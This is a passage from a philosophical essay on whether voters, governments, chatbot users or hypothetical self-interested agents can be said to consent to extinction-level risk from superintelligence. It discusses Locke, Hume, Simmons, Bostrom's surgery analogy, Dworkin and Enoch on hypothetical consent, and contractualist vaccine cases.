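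Her main objection is that a majority can't give up other people's claims. However many willing passengers were in the car on the mountain road, they could not have accepted the risk on the cyclist's behalf. Similarly, if five patients who each needed a different organ voted with a sixth on whether to kill him for his, he would lose five to one in a fair vote but still have a claim not to be killed. It is hard to see how 4.8 billion people could waive that claim for him if five can't.

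Taken by itself, this objection rules out too much. A parliament that raises the speed limit on motorways can predict that more people will die, including some who opposed the change, and few of us would say it had violated their rights. I would instead distinguish between waiving a claim and overriding it. Only the person who holds a claim can waive it, and afterwards she has no complaint. A government can sometimes override her claim, but then it owes her a justification, and the majority's vote is only part of that justification.

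The rest of the justification is fairly easy to supply for the speed limit, because the extra risk to each person is tiny, road traffic can pass Hansson's test of working to everyone's advantage, and the losing side may win the next election if deaths rise too far. Under majority rule in general, people accept losing some votes partly because they expect to win others, but there are no more elections if an extinction-level gamble goes wrong. A prohibition can also do lasting harm, because some people may die waiting for a cure, but its opponents can campaign to lift it.

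A 60% vote might be enough to authorise a tiny risk that came with benefits for everyone. It would do much less to justify a 10% risk, because almost all of the justification owed to the 3.2 billion people outside that majority would have to come from something other than the vote.

### Consent through governments

Nobody has ever held a world referendum, but governments routinely sign treaties on their citizens' behalf. Researchers on solar geoengineering, which reflects sunlight, have considered whether governments could consent to dangerous research in the same way. In 2009 Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, a philosopher and two climate scientists, adapted the ethics of experiments on human and animal subjects to geoengineering research. Their Principle of Respect would require scientists to get the global public's consent, through its governmental representatives, before starting any such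 research outside a computer model.

In a later chapter, Morrow and colleagues applied the principle only to large-scale experiments. Scientists who sprayed particles from a single aeroplane to study how they react would not need the world's permission, because so little material couldn't noticeably alter the climate. Morrow and colleagues admit that the line between small tests and large experiments is fuzzy. It would be fuzzier for AI, because developers may not know how much a model can do until they have trained it.

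Under this principle, governments would give proxy consent, and their authority to give it varies. An elected government has some claim to speak for its citizens, including those who voted against it, while a dictatorship has much less. Even in a democracy, a party can win a large majority of seats with a minority of the votes. In Britain's 2024 election, the Labour Party won nearly two-thirds of the seats in the House of Commons with about a third of the votes. Internationally, a bare majority of the 193 members of the United Nations could represent less than a twentieth of the world's population, while India and China, with two votes between them, have more than a third. Weighting the votes by population would fix that problem but bring back the problem of the outvoted minority.

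Wong observed in 2016 that researchers had often called for consent to geoengineering without saying much about what consent is. He allowed that representative government might make decisions about geoengineering legitimate. Horton, Reynolds and colleagues, in *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy* (2024), likewise reject the claim that solar geoengineering is inherently incompatible with democracy. They argue that democracy need not be deliberative to serve as a standard for governing the technology.

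One of their co-authors, David Keith, helped to lead the experiment that tested these ideas most severely, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx). This was a Harvard project to release a small amount of mineral dust from a high-altitude balloon and measure its effects. The team planned a flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, in June 2021 to test the equipment without releasing any dust. That February the Saami Council, which represents organisations of the Indigenous Saami people in the Nordic countries and Russia, joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding that the organisers cancel the flight. They complained that nobody had consulted the Saami or the Swedish public, and they considered the technology too dangerous to pursue at all. At the end of March the project's advisory committee recommended a postponement, and the Swedish Space Corporation, which was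 to launch the balloon, called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

The flight would not have needed global consent under the later version of the Principle of Respect, since a balloon that releases nothing can't change the climate. But the objectors worried about where the research would lead. They had no legal veto, and the Saami Council is separate from the elected Saami parliament in Sweden. They succeeded because Harvard depended on a Swedish partner that cared about their opposition. An AI company that trains models on its own computers needs such goodwill less. People in very hot countries who might have wanted the research also had no more say than the Saami had at the start.

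### Who sets the acceptable risk from AI

Congress could prohibit superintelligence in the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are, without waiting for the rest of the world. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar published in September 2026, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence and would pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place. The ban would be permanent, so the bill is stricter than the Statement, although a later Congress could repeal it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Congress with a Republican majority.

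Most voters may therefore oppose superintelligence while their representatives leave it legal. In an election, people can't vote on AI separately from taxes, immigration and other issues, and Labow reports that 39% of American adults trust neither party to handle AI well. Congress's failure to legislate doesn't mean it has approved the risk.

A British House of Commons committee wants the government to decide explicitly which risks society should accept. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that these decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with advice from researchers and industry. Companies would not have the final say, and the public would have no direct vote, although voters could remove the government afterwards if society survived.

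The committee found that Britain isn't ready to make such decisions. The first of the ten gaps it lists is the lack of any definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds, so ministers have no agreed figure to judge a forecast like Hubinger's against. The government also has no statutory right of access to the models and no power to halt their deployment. The AI Security Institute, the state body that tests the models, relies on the companies' voluntary cooperation. Like a poll respondent, a government with no power to stop a project can't withhold consent to it.

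New laws could give ministers those powers within Britain. But most advanced models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. The committee is now gathering evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Without such an agreement, the British would still bear whatever risk the American and Chinese companies create, even if Parliament set the acceptable risk of extinction at zero.

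## Tacit consent: the people who use AI chatbots

Neither voters nor governments have approved the risk, but the companies could answer that their customers have. More than a billion people use AI products, most of them by choice, and they can stop whenever they like. Coxon's resignation made the warnings headline news. A person who hears those warnings and then asks Claude to plan her holiday has apparently decided that the risk is worth taking, and tacit consent doesn't require her to say so.

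Some people use AI chatbots even though they think AI is likely to destroy humanity. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 US adults between 23 and 27 October 2025, starting the day after the *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared. It found that 58% had used a chatbot and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity at some point. Even if all of the 42% who had never used a chatbot held this view, the other 11% of adults who held it must have been users, which means that at least 19% of users held it.

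The journalist Sigal Samuel called this claim "Our use is our consent" and rejected it in *Objection 1* (Samuel, 2024), part of a Vox article on whether AI companies need the public's permission. She argued that much of the public doesn't know the technology's downsides, such as the energy it consumes, and that fear of falling behind at work leads other people to use technology they would rather avoid. She said she would leave X if it didn't seem important for her job. She also argued that people who agree to a chatbot haven't agreed to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she describes as a general-purpose reasoning machine that outstrips humans.

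Her point about ignorance was stronger in 2024 than it is now, at least on extinction. Her point about AGI holds up better, although chatbots are not the single-purpose tools she contrasts with it. Companies keep increasing the capabilities of the same models that write grocery lists, so a customer who pays for each upgrade is helping to fund the progress that worries Hubinger. But a customer who uses today's model accepts at most that model's risk, which Hubinger calls low, and not the risk from its successors.

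### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

The idea that using something can amount to agreeing to it has a long history in political philosophy. John Locke held that nobody is subject to a government without his own consent. Since few people expressly promise to obey one, he argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (Locke, 1689) that anyone who enjoys any part of a country, even by simply being there, tacitly consents to obey its laws. This applies whether he owns land, takes "a lodging only for a week" or just travels on the highway.

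A company that treats use as consent needs a principle like Locke's, but he limited it. The obligation "begins and ends with the enjoyment", so a landowner who sells his land is free to join another country, whereas a chatbot user who closes her account is in as much danger as before. Locke also denied that a father could bind his children by any agreement, so a mother's use of ChatGPT would not commit hers. And he thought that people could not agree to put themselves under anyone's absolute, arbitrary power, because they have no such power over their own lives to give away. An AI that took control of the world would come close to being a ruler of that kind, though accepting a risk of death is not the same as accepting such a ruler.

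Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that tacit consent is possible only where a person thinks the matter depends on his choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages is not free to leave his country, so his staying does not show that he consents to its government. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and "must leap into the ocean, and perish" to get off. Remaining on the ship does not show that the man agrees to the captain's rule. Hume did accept that a foreigner gives fairly genuine tacit consent when he settles in a country whose ruler and laws he already knows.

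A well-informed person who starts using a chatbot is like the foreigner with regard to the chatbot itself, because she knew what people said about it and could have done without it. With regard to extinction, she is more like the sleeping passenger, except that the passenger could jump overboard and she has no way to escape.

### What a user agrees to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January, apply to individual users in most of the world. They contain a plain statement of tacit consent: "By using our Services, you agree to these Terms." Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, too, a person can form a contract simply by using the services. Among other things, a user outside Europe agrees that:

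- the chatbot's answers may be wrong, and she uses them at her "sole risk"
- OpenAI's total liability will not exceed $100 or what she paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater
- most disputes will go to a private arbitrator, and she won't join a class action
- OpenAI may use what she types to improve its services, though she can opt out of having it train models on her words.

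The terms do not mention extinction, catastrophe or loss of control over AI. The "sole risk" clause concerns what a user does with the chatbot's answers, such as following bad medical advice, so a lawyer would have to stretch it to cover them. The danger Hubinger described comes from building ever more capable models, and it would reach a user even if she never read an answer. OpenAI may cut off anyone whose use could cause "risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else", but users have no matching right to stop OpenAI when its work endangers them.

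Birhane (2026) analysed the terms of six generative AI services from the position of a consumer in the EU, and notes that people generally don't understand terms of use well, even though these are legally binding. Courts may have good reasons to enforce a contract that a customer never read, because commerce would be difficult otherwise. But those reasons concern refunds and lawsuits, and don't explain how the customer could have consented to a danger to her life that the contract doesn't mention.

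### When silence counts

The philosopher A. John Simmons gave the standard account of when silence amounts to consent. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, imagines a chairman who tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at 8:00 instead of the usual Thursday, and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks. The members have now consented, and the chairman has gained a right to move the meeting that he did not have before. Simmons thinks silence can do this only under five conditions:

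1. The person knows that the situation calls for her consent.
2. She has a reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to do it.
3. She knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting won't have extremely harmful consequences for her.

The chairman could not, for example, require objectors to cut off an arm, or to resign and forfeit their benefits. But the members' silence would still count as consent if they were merely nervous about speaking up, or afraid that he might not give them a lift to the station.

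Chatbot users do not know that anyone is seeking their consent to an extinction-level risk. A new user knows that she is agreeing to something when she opens an account, but no company has told her that it will treat her use as permission to endanger humanity. She may know about the danger without knowing that anyone thinks she has accepted it, just as a man who has read about a chemical plant's safety record doesn't think that buying the plant's paint means he approves of that record.

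The companies have not set a period for objections either. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for never asking people whether they wanted chatbots. OpenAI's terms include a procedure for refusing arbitration, but not for refusing the risk of extinction. A new user who wants to keep her right to go to court has 30 days to fill in a form, and nothing in the terms takes away her account if she does. If she has read far enough to find the form, her silence after 30 days comes close to what Simmons requires for tacit consent.

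Chatbot use better meets the conditions that refusing be easy and that people lose little by it. OpenAI tells users that they are free to stop at any time, and most of them would lose only a convenience, like the lift to the station. A programmer whose employer insists on AI tools might lose her job, which is more like having to resign from the board. Even for people who would lose little, stopping is a poor way to object, because OpenAI can't distinguish a customer who left in protest from one who got bored or switched to Gemini.

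Even if these conditions are too strict, chatbot users also fall short of the minimal standard that *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defends. On that standard, a person needs to understand only that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what the request is for. Chatbot users don't meet it because no one has made a request.

Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, offers the companies a more promising approach. Replying to Simmons, he interprets tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that someone has actually consented, which further evidence can overturn. A company could then presume that a contented customer accepts the risk until she says otherwise. But many people have said otherwise, to pollsters or by signing the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and some of them must be customers. A company also has no basis for presuming the consent of someone who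 has never opened an account.

### People who never use AI

Better procedures could fix most of these faults. Suppose the AI companies showed all their users a notice before releasing a new model. The notice would warn of a 1% chance that the model would kill everyone, explain that anyone who kept using the product after 1 March would count as accepting that chance, and include a button for objecting without penalty. This would satisfy all five conditions. Now suppose 900 million users kept using the product without objecting, 100 million pressed the button, and the companies released the model anyway. The 100 million objectors would face the same 1% chance of death as the other users, and so would the seven billion people who never saw the notice.

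People who refuse to use a chatbot give up its benefits but still face the risk, whereas someone can avoid the risk of riding in a car with bad brakes by turning down the lift. The companies could respect the objectors' refusal only by cancelling the release for everyone, which would bring back the individual veto and its problems.

This also makes using a chatbot poor evidence that someone accepts the risk. Someone who finds the risk intolerable and someone who finds it reasonable will both be exposed whatever they do, so both may as well use a chatbot for help with tasks like email. If they are equally likely to use ChatGPT, we can't infer from a person's use of it which view she holds.

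Use and opinion are somewhat connected. YouGov (2026) found in March that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be entirely or mostly negative, compared with 62% of those who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves. Some of these people may be avoiding AI in protest, while others have no interest in it or no need for it. But if using AI counts as accepting the risk, not using it should arguably count as refusing. By that standard, the companies have carried on even though most of the world's population has refused.

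### Paying for development

Many users pay the AI companies, which goes beyond tolerating them. Suppose that a billion users were equally responsible for a 10% chance of extinction. Each would add one chance in ten billion, a danger to herself so small that self-interest would give her no reason to stop. But extinction would kill eight billion people, so each user would be responsible for 0.8 expected deaths, which a conscientious person might find harder to ignore. The true figure for a typical user is probably far lower, since many pay nothing and investors supply much of the money.

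The figure, whatever it is, affects her share of the blame but not whether she has consented. A motorist who buys petrol helps to warm the planet, and if a flood destroys her house she may have less right to complain than a neighbour who cycles, but she never agreed to the flood. If users do share the blame, it is for endangering people who neither pay for chatbots nor get anything from them, and that is hardly a reason to think those people have consented.

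Simmons thinks Locke made a mistake of this sort about government. People who enjoy a country's roads and police may owe it obedience out of fairness or gratitude, roughly as someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions. Locke mistook this for consent. Someone who benefits from AI might likewise owe its makers something, such as her subscription fee, but she would owe them her acceptance of a 10% chance of death only if she had received an extraordinary benefit.

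Demand for chatbots shows that people want them in a world where everybody else has them. It doesn't show that they prefer that world to one without chatbots, even though an economist might call demand better evidence of what people want than any questionnaire. Samuel mentions a survey in which many young people wished that social media had never existed but felt pressure to be on it. A law student may likewise use AI because her classmates do, even though the whole class would vote to ban it. She can't express that preference as a customer, because cancelling her own subscription leaves her classmates with theirs.

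A large enough boycott, however, would deprive the companies of income and might force them to stop. Customers would have to organise it, though, and someone who has never paid for AI has no payment to withhold. A bank that buys 10,000 subscriptions would therefore have more influence than a village that buys none.

### What continued use shows

Of the chatbot users in the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 85% said they had found chatbots helpful. That figure, together with the 53% of adults who thought AI likely to destroy humanity, doesn't establish that many people know the danger and have decided to live with it. Users who found chatbots helpful made up about 49% of adults, so the overlap with the 53% could be as large as 49% of adults or as small as 2%, or even zero given rounding and sampling error. Regular use was also less common than the 85% might suggest. Only a third of the users, or about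 19% of adults, used a chatbot every day or frequently, and another third rarely did.

It is also unclear how seriously people meant their predictions. Only 20% of adults thought it "very likely" that AI would destroy humanity, and the question set no time limit. On other questions, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, while 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. At least 24% must have called both likely, though the two are hard to reconcile. Some respondents may have used "likely" for anything they could imagine happening. People with such vague fears probably haven't weighed them against the usefulness of a chatbot, so using one doesn't show that they judged the risk worth taking. Their survey answers are also weak evidence that they would refuse the risk.

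Others may have consistent views. While 32% of respondents expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on their own lives, 47% expected a mostly negative effect on humanity. Someone can like the tool on her phone and dislike where the industry is heading. Simmons adds that approval would not amount to consent in any case, because consent is an act that gives another person a right, while approval is only an attitude. For example, a board member can vote for a plan she dislikes, or like a plan that nobody has put to a vote.

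Use and approval have also moved in different directions. In 2025 Gallup reported that people with experience of AI viewed it more favourably, and suggested that acceptance might grow with use. A year later, Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had become less favourable after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. Landymore, in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*, reports a Pew poll in which only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect, even though people were using chatbots more than ever. A company that counted each new user as a supporter would have wrongly concluded that support was growing that year.

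## Consent people would give out of self-interest: Bostrom's comparison with surgery

People who haven't agreed to a risk might still agree if someone showed them what they stood to gain. Early in 2026, the philosopher Nick Bostrom provided material for such an argument. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) concludes that launching superintelligence fairly soon could lengthen the lives of the people now alive, even if it had a large chance of killing them all. This was surprising because Bostrom has written about human extinction for more than twenty years, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the dangers of AI a serious subject.

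Bostrom compares AI development to heart surgery, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. A patient with severe coronary disease can expect to live several more months without an operation, and her risk of dying on any given day is small but rising. She might die during bypass surgery, but if it works she gains many years in better health. Bostrom thinks humanity is in a similar position, because 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and everyone now alive will eventually die too. He expects that a superintelligence would cure diseases and reverse ageing if it did what people intended.

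### How much risk a longer life is worth

Bostrom's simplest model has two options. If nobody ever launches superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If somebody launches it now, there is a probability *x* that everyone dies immediately. Otherwise, medicine lowers each person's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, and keeps it there. At that rate people would live for roughly another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007). Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

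(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 shows that the chance of survival must be more than about 3%, so *x* can be as high as about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. He also works through a more modest case, in which success gives people 60 years instead of 40. The condition is then (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit falls to 33%.

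These limits are for a person with an average number of years left. For someone with *L* years left, a success that adds 20 years is worth the risk only if (1 − *x*) × (*L* + 20) is greater than *L*, which means that *x* must be below 20/(*L* + 20). Bostrom doesn't give limits by age, but they follow from his reasoning:

| Years left without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk if success adds 20 years | Highest acceptable risk if success gives 1,400 years |
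|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25% | 95.7% |
| 40 | 33% | 97.1% |
| 8 | 71% | 99.4% |

If success brings 1,400 years of life, young and old should accept almost the same risk, because 1,400 years is far more than either group has left. If success adds only 20 years, their interests conflict. At a 30% risk of extinction, someone with 8 years left would gain almost 12 years of life expectancy, while someone with 60 years left would lose 4.

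### Waiting for a safer operation

A patient can also postpone surgery until a better technique is available. Bostrom models this option by supposing that safety research reduces the risk of extinction by a fixed proportion each year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth every year, the first year of waiting removes two percentage points of risk, but the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in that year and missing the cure. These roughly balance, so the best launch date is only eight months away. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting removes five points, which clearly outweighs that chance of dying. The best date is then about nine years away, when the risk has fallen to 19%. If safety research achieves nothing, an immediate launch maximises life expectancy even at a risk of 95%.

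Other assumptions change the limits more. Many people care less about a year in the distant future than about next year. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, 40 years are worth about 18 and 1,400 years only about 33. Under Bostrom's formulas, the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching then drops from 97% to about 44%. With the modest gain of 20 years, it drops from 33% to about 15%, which isn't far above the 10% that Hubinger gave as a minimum. Other assumptions raise the limit again. For instance, if life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today, the 44% limit becomes 72%.

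In his more complex models, Bostrom assumes that researchers will learn most about safety once they have a finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly until AGI is possible, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He also prefers to let safety tests guide the launch date rather than fix it in advance. The best date is earlier if the worst-off are given extra weight, because people who are old, sick or poor generally have less to lose, and many of them don't have long to live. It is later if medicine finds a way to slow ageing without superintelligence, because people could then wait longer, like a patient whose condition has become less urgent.

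Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much lower limits. They ask what risk of immediate extinction a planner acting for humanity would accept in order to raise economic growth from 1.75% a year to 30%. With the same 3% discount rate, the answer falls from 45% to 0.3% when their measure of the planner's aversion to risk rises from 1 to 1.5, and to about one in 87,000 when it reaches 2. When the measure is above 1, extra wealth can't raise welfare past a ceiling, so no amount of growth makes up for a substantial risk of losing everything. These figures aren't directly comparable with Bostrom's, because the planner gains wealth while his patients gain centuries of life. But reasonable people differ in their aversion to risk by at least this much, and calculation can't settle how averse they should be.

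Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent. He warns that a badly run pause could make things worse, but writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In the forum discussion, he added that he doesn't endorse this perspective all things considered, and regards it as one possible part of a more plausible view.

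### From self-interest to consent

Bostrom doesn't argue that anybody has consented to the risk or would consent to it. Someone who wanted to defend a launch could, however, extend his calculation into an argument from hypothetical consent:

1. A launch at the current level of risk would raise each person's life expectancy.
2. A well-informed person looking after her own interests would therefore agree to it.
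3. If everyone would agree to a launch on those terms, it wrongs nobody, even though the companies never asked.

Bostrom argues only for something close to the opening premise, and only for the average person. If success adds 20 years, a newborn with 73 years ahead should accept a risk of no more than about 22%, compared with 33% for the average person. The premise also assumes that the benefits reach everyone. One reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked why anyone should expect that, since elites might keep the treatments for themselves and some countries might never get them. Suppose a farmer in Malawi has 40 years left and thinks he has a 1% chance of receiving the treatment. His life expectancy after a successful launch is then about 54 years instead of 1,400, and the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 25%. If he is certain that the treatment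 won't reach him, and expects nothing else from AI, no risk is worth taking.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that people give any kind of consent to something merely because they would all gain from it and would agree if asked. In *The Original Position* (1973), he criticised John Rawls, who had defended principles of justice on the grounds that people would choose them if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". He imagined owning a painting that he would have sold for $100 on Monday, before he discovered on Tuesday that it was valuable. He argued that no court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted that price on Monday.

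Dworkin accepted that there can be good reasons for holding people to terms they would have agreed to, such as that the terms are fair or serve everyone's interests. But then the fairness or the interests justify the terms, and the imagined agreement adds nothing. If Bostrom's figures are right, the longer lives are a strong reason in favour of a launch, and a government could cite them to the people it exposes. Those people could still complain that nobody asked them, and showing that the launch was good for them wouldn't answer that complaint.

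This seems too strict for the hiker whom a driver finds unconscious in the snow, since almost everyone thinks it matters what he would have said. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), the philosopher David Enoch explains why by separating two concerns that are both called autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over one's own affairs, and non-alienation is living in accordance with one's deepest commitments. Only actual consent can satisfy the concern for sovereignty, but hypothetical consent can matter for non-alienation. If a Jehovah's Witness arrives at a hospital unconscious and in need of blood, she can't decide anything, but it still matters that she would refuse, because a transfusion would violate the convictions she has lived by.

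If the same patient were awake and refused the blood, the surgeon would not be entitled to give it to her on the theory that she would agree under better conditions. Most of the people exposed to AI can also answer for themselves. Many have already told pollsters that they don't want superintelligence, and claiming that they would want it if they thought more clearly doesn't override their answer.

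Sovereignty has a limit here, because anyone with the final say over a risk that falls on everyone would hold a veto over everybody else. When a decision can't leave each person in control, it matters more that people could endorse it in light of what they care about. This is probably the best reason to give hypothetical consent some weight in decisions about AI. Judging whether people could endorse a decision takes much more than a forecast of life expectancy, because the forecast has to be combined with what they value.

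### What people would agree to

People often refuse gambles that would lengthen their lives on average. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them, and that they may still refuse if winning also adds an extra year. He accounts for this reluctance with a standard formula, using a typical degree of risk aversion from health economics. Leaving discounting aside, the formula implies that a person with that degree of risk aversion and 40 years left would accept a 50% chance of immediate death in exchange for a 50% chance of living 102 more years. It seems unlikely that most 35-year-olds would accept that gamble.

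The Australian survey that Noetel reported offers a more direct comparison. Half the respondents refused even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for 20 more years of life and a solution to climate change. Under Bostrom's simple formula, a risk of up to 33% is worth taking for the 20 years alone. Some respondents may have misjudged their own interests, and their answers had no real consequences, but they may also have been thinking about more than their own lifespans.

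In *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström objects that the analysis replaces people's preferences with a single-minded interest in their own well-being. He believes that most people care about other things too. He cares about future generations, for example, and the calculation doesn't reflect that. He expects that an average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and wouldn't name even 1%.

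Bostrom does discuss concern for other people. A grandmother who would benefit from an early launch might prefer a later one for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait. But the grandchildren might prefer an earlier one for her sake, so he thinks these preferences may roughly cancel out. That is plausible for relatives who are alive now, but there is no opposing preference to cancel out the wish that humanity should continue after everyone now alive has died. Growiec and Prettner suggest a related reason why people might accept a risk of their own death more readily than the same risk of extinction, which is that people who die can take comfort in leaving children behind, but not if everyone dies.

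Even mild concern for future generations can make the best launch date much later. Another reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic timing model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date moved from eight months away to eleven years away. These people would still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the risk of extinction at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

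An advocate of hypothetical consent could reply that people are confused about what they want, and that they would choose the longer life if they thought more clearly. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he rejects a kind that offers radical life extension at a 95% risk of killing everyone. The better informed and more rational the imagined person is, the more reliably she identifies what is good for her. But if the advocate also removes her attachment to her descendants and her dread of gambling with the world, she becomes a different person, and we can learn little about the original woman from her agreement. On Enoch's account, that agreement would no longer show that the launch fits the original woman's commitments.

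Guessing at other people's choices is unreliable even when the person guessing knows them well. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people responsible for deciding for them systematically underestimated this reluctance. Bostrom uses the study to argue that old people value more life, which supports his case for hurrying. But the study also illustrates the danger of inferring consent from someone else's estimate. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that people's stated preferences can differ from their interests for many reasons, including love for a grandchild.

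### Who decides about the operation

Häggström's other complaint is that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence but, as in 2025, does not demand everyone's agreement.

The complaint is accurate, although Bostrom was asking when a launch would benefit people and left open who should decide. He addressed that question only when Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, raised it in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Kulveit objected that Bostrom's version of the surgery leaves the decision to a planner who adds up welfare and ignores the patient's own preferences. Bostrom answered that in surgery the patient "presumably gets to make the final decision", but a calculation can still help her make it. He thought one could likewise study the consequences of different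 launch dates without settling who should choose among them.

This is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it removes much of the comparison's appeal. Surgery with a high risk of death seems acceptable largely because the patient chooses it. If she declines, the hospital doesn't operate on her, and other patients can still have the surgery. A launch of superintelligence would impose the risk on all eight billion people at once, including healthy children and people who had refused it. A surgeon who imposed an operation in that way would be committing a crime, even if it raised the patients' average life expectancy.

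### Killing 97% to give 3% long lives

The reader who reran the timing model also found a stranger implication in one of Bostrom's footnotes, where *x* can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies as well as for the probability that everyone dies. Suppose that someone could give 3% of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97%. The average would be 42 years, compared with 40 now. Under the simple model, the plan is therefore better than the status quo and exactly as good as a launch with a 97% risk of extinction. Almost everyone would call the plan an atrocity, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it to the launch, because the surviving 3% could have children.

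Bostrom replied in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the model shows only that life expectancy would rise under the stated assumptions, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out matters such as distribution, which he considers elsewhere in the paper. He also suggested two differences between killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to progress. The killing may be worse even if the results are equally good on average. It would also give everyone the same chance beforehand but leave people extremely unequal afterwards, which some egalitarians think is bad in itself.

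His first answer defends the model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the model to show that people would consent. If the 3% are chosen at random, each person faces the same odds as in the launch: a 97% chance of death and a 3% chance of 1,400 years of life. A purely self-interested person would have to agree to both or to neither. Ex ante contractualism, which judges a risky act by what each person could reasonably reject beforehand, faces the same difficulty. The distinction between killing people and allowing progress is also more useful to a government that permits a launch than to the company that carries it out.

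The problem remains with more moderate figures. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch date in the basic timing model is about nine years away, when the risk of extinction is still 32%. By the same calculation, a lottery that killed almost a third of humanity and gave everyone else 1,400 years of life would be just as good. Everyone who entered would gain several centuries of life expectancy, but the organisers would still need to get their consent first.

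## Justifying a risk to each person: the vaccination cases

A lottery that killed almost a third of humanity could still raise average life expectancy, because some people's extra centuries would offset other people's deaths in the average. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, add up gains and losses across people in much the same way. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, says that many people who build AI lean towards utilitarianism and warns that they might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs.

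Contractualists refuse to add up benefits and harms across people like this. They hold that an act is right if it follows principles that no one could reasonably reject. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). The theory appeals to anyone who wants to impose a risk on eight billion people without asking them, because it requires that the risk be justified to each person but doesn't require their permission.

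### Objections taken one at a time

In Scanlon's procedure, a person can object to a principle only because of what it does to her. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, explains that she can't add her neighbours' burdens to her own or appeal to impersonal values. The procedure then compares the strongest objection to a principle with the strongest objection to each alternative. She can't reasonably reject a principle because it burdens her if every alternative would burden somebody else much more.

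In Scanlon's own example, a worker named Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes, which would annoy millions of viewers. If we add up the viewers' annoyance, it will outweigh Jones's pain once there are enough viewers. But if we compare Jones with each viewer individually, no viewer's objection is nearly as strong as his, so his colleagues must interrupt the broadcast.

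The objections are also general. They have to rest on reasons anyone in a given position would have, such as avoiding bodily injury or keeping control over one's own body, and not on one person's unusual tastes.

In the transmitter room everybody knows who will suffer and how much, but when a company or a government imposes a risk, nobody knows who will suffer. An exposed person might object to her chance of being harmed, or to the harm itself if it comes. Contractualists disagree about which of these objections counts, and a vaccination case has become their standard test.

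### Three vaccines

Johann Frick imagined a virus that will kill one million young children unless they receive a vaccine. There is capacity to make only one kind, which every child will get. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's three options, which are easier to follow with names than with Frick's numbers:

- The *disabling vaccine* saves every child, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
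- The *chancy vaccine* gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Each child's fate is independent of the others'.
- The *selective vaccine* leaves 999,000 children unharmed and does nothing for the other 1,000, whom doctors have already identified by a genetic trait.

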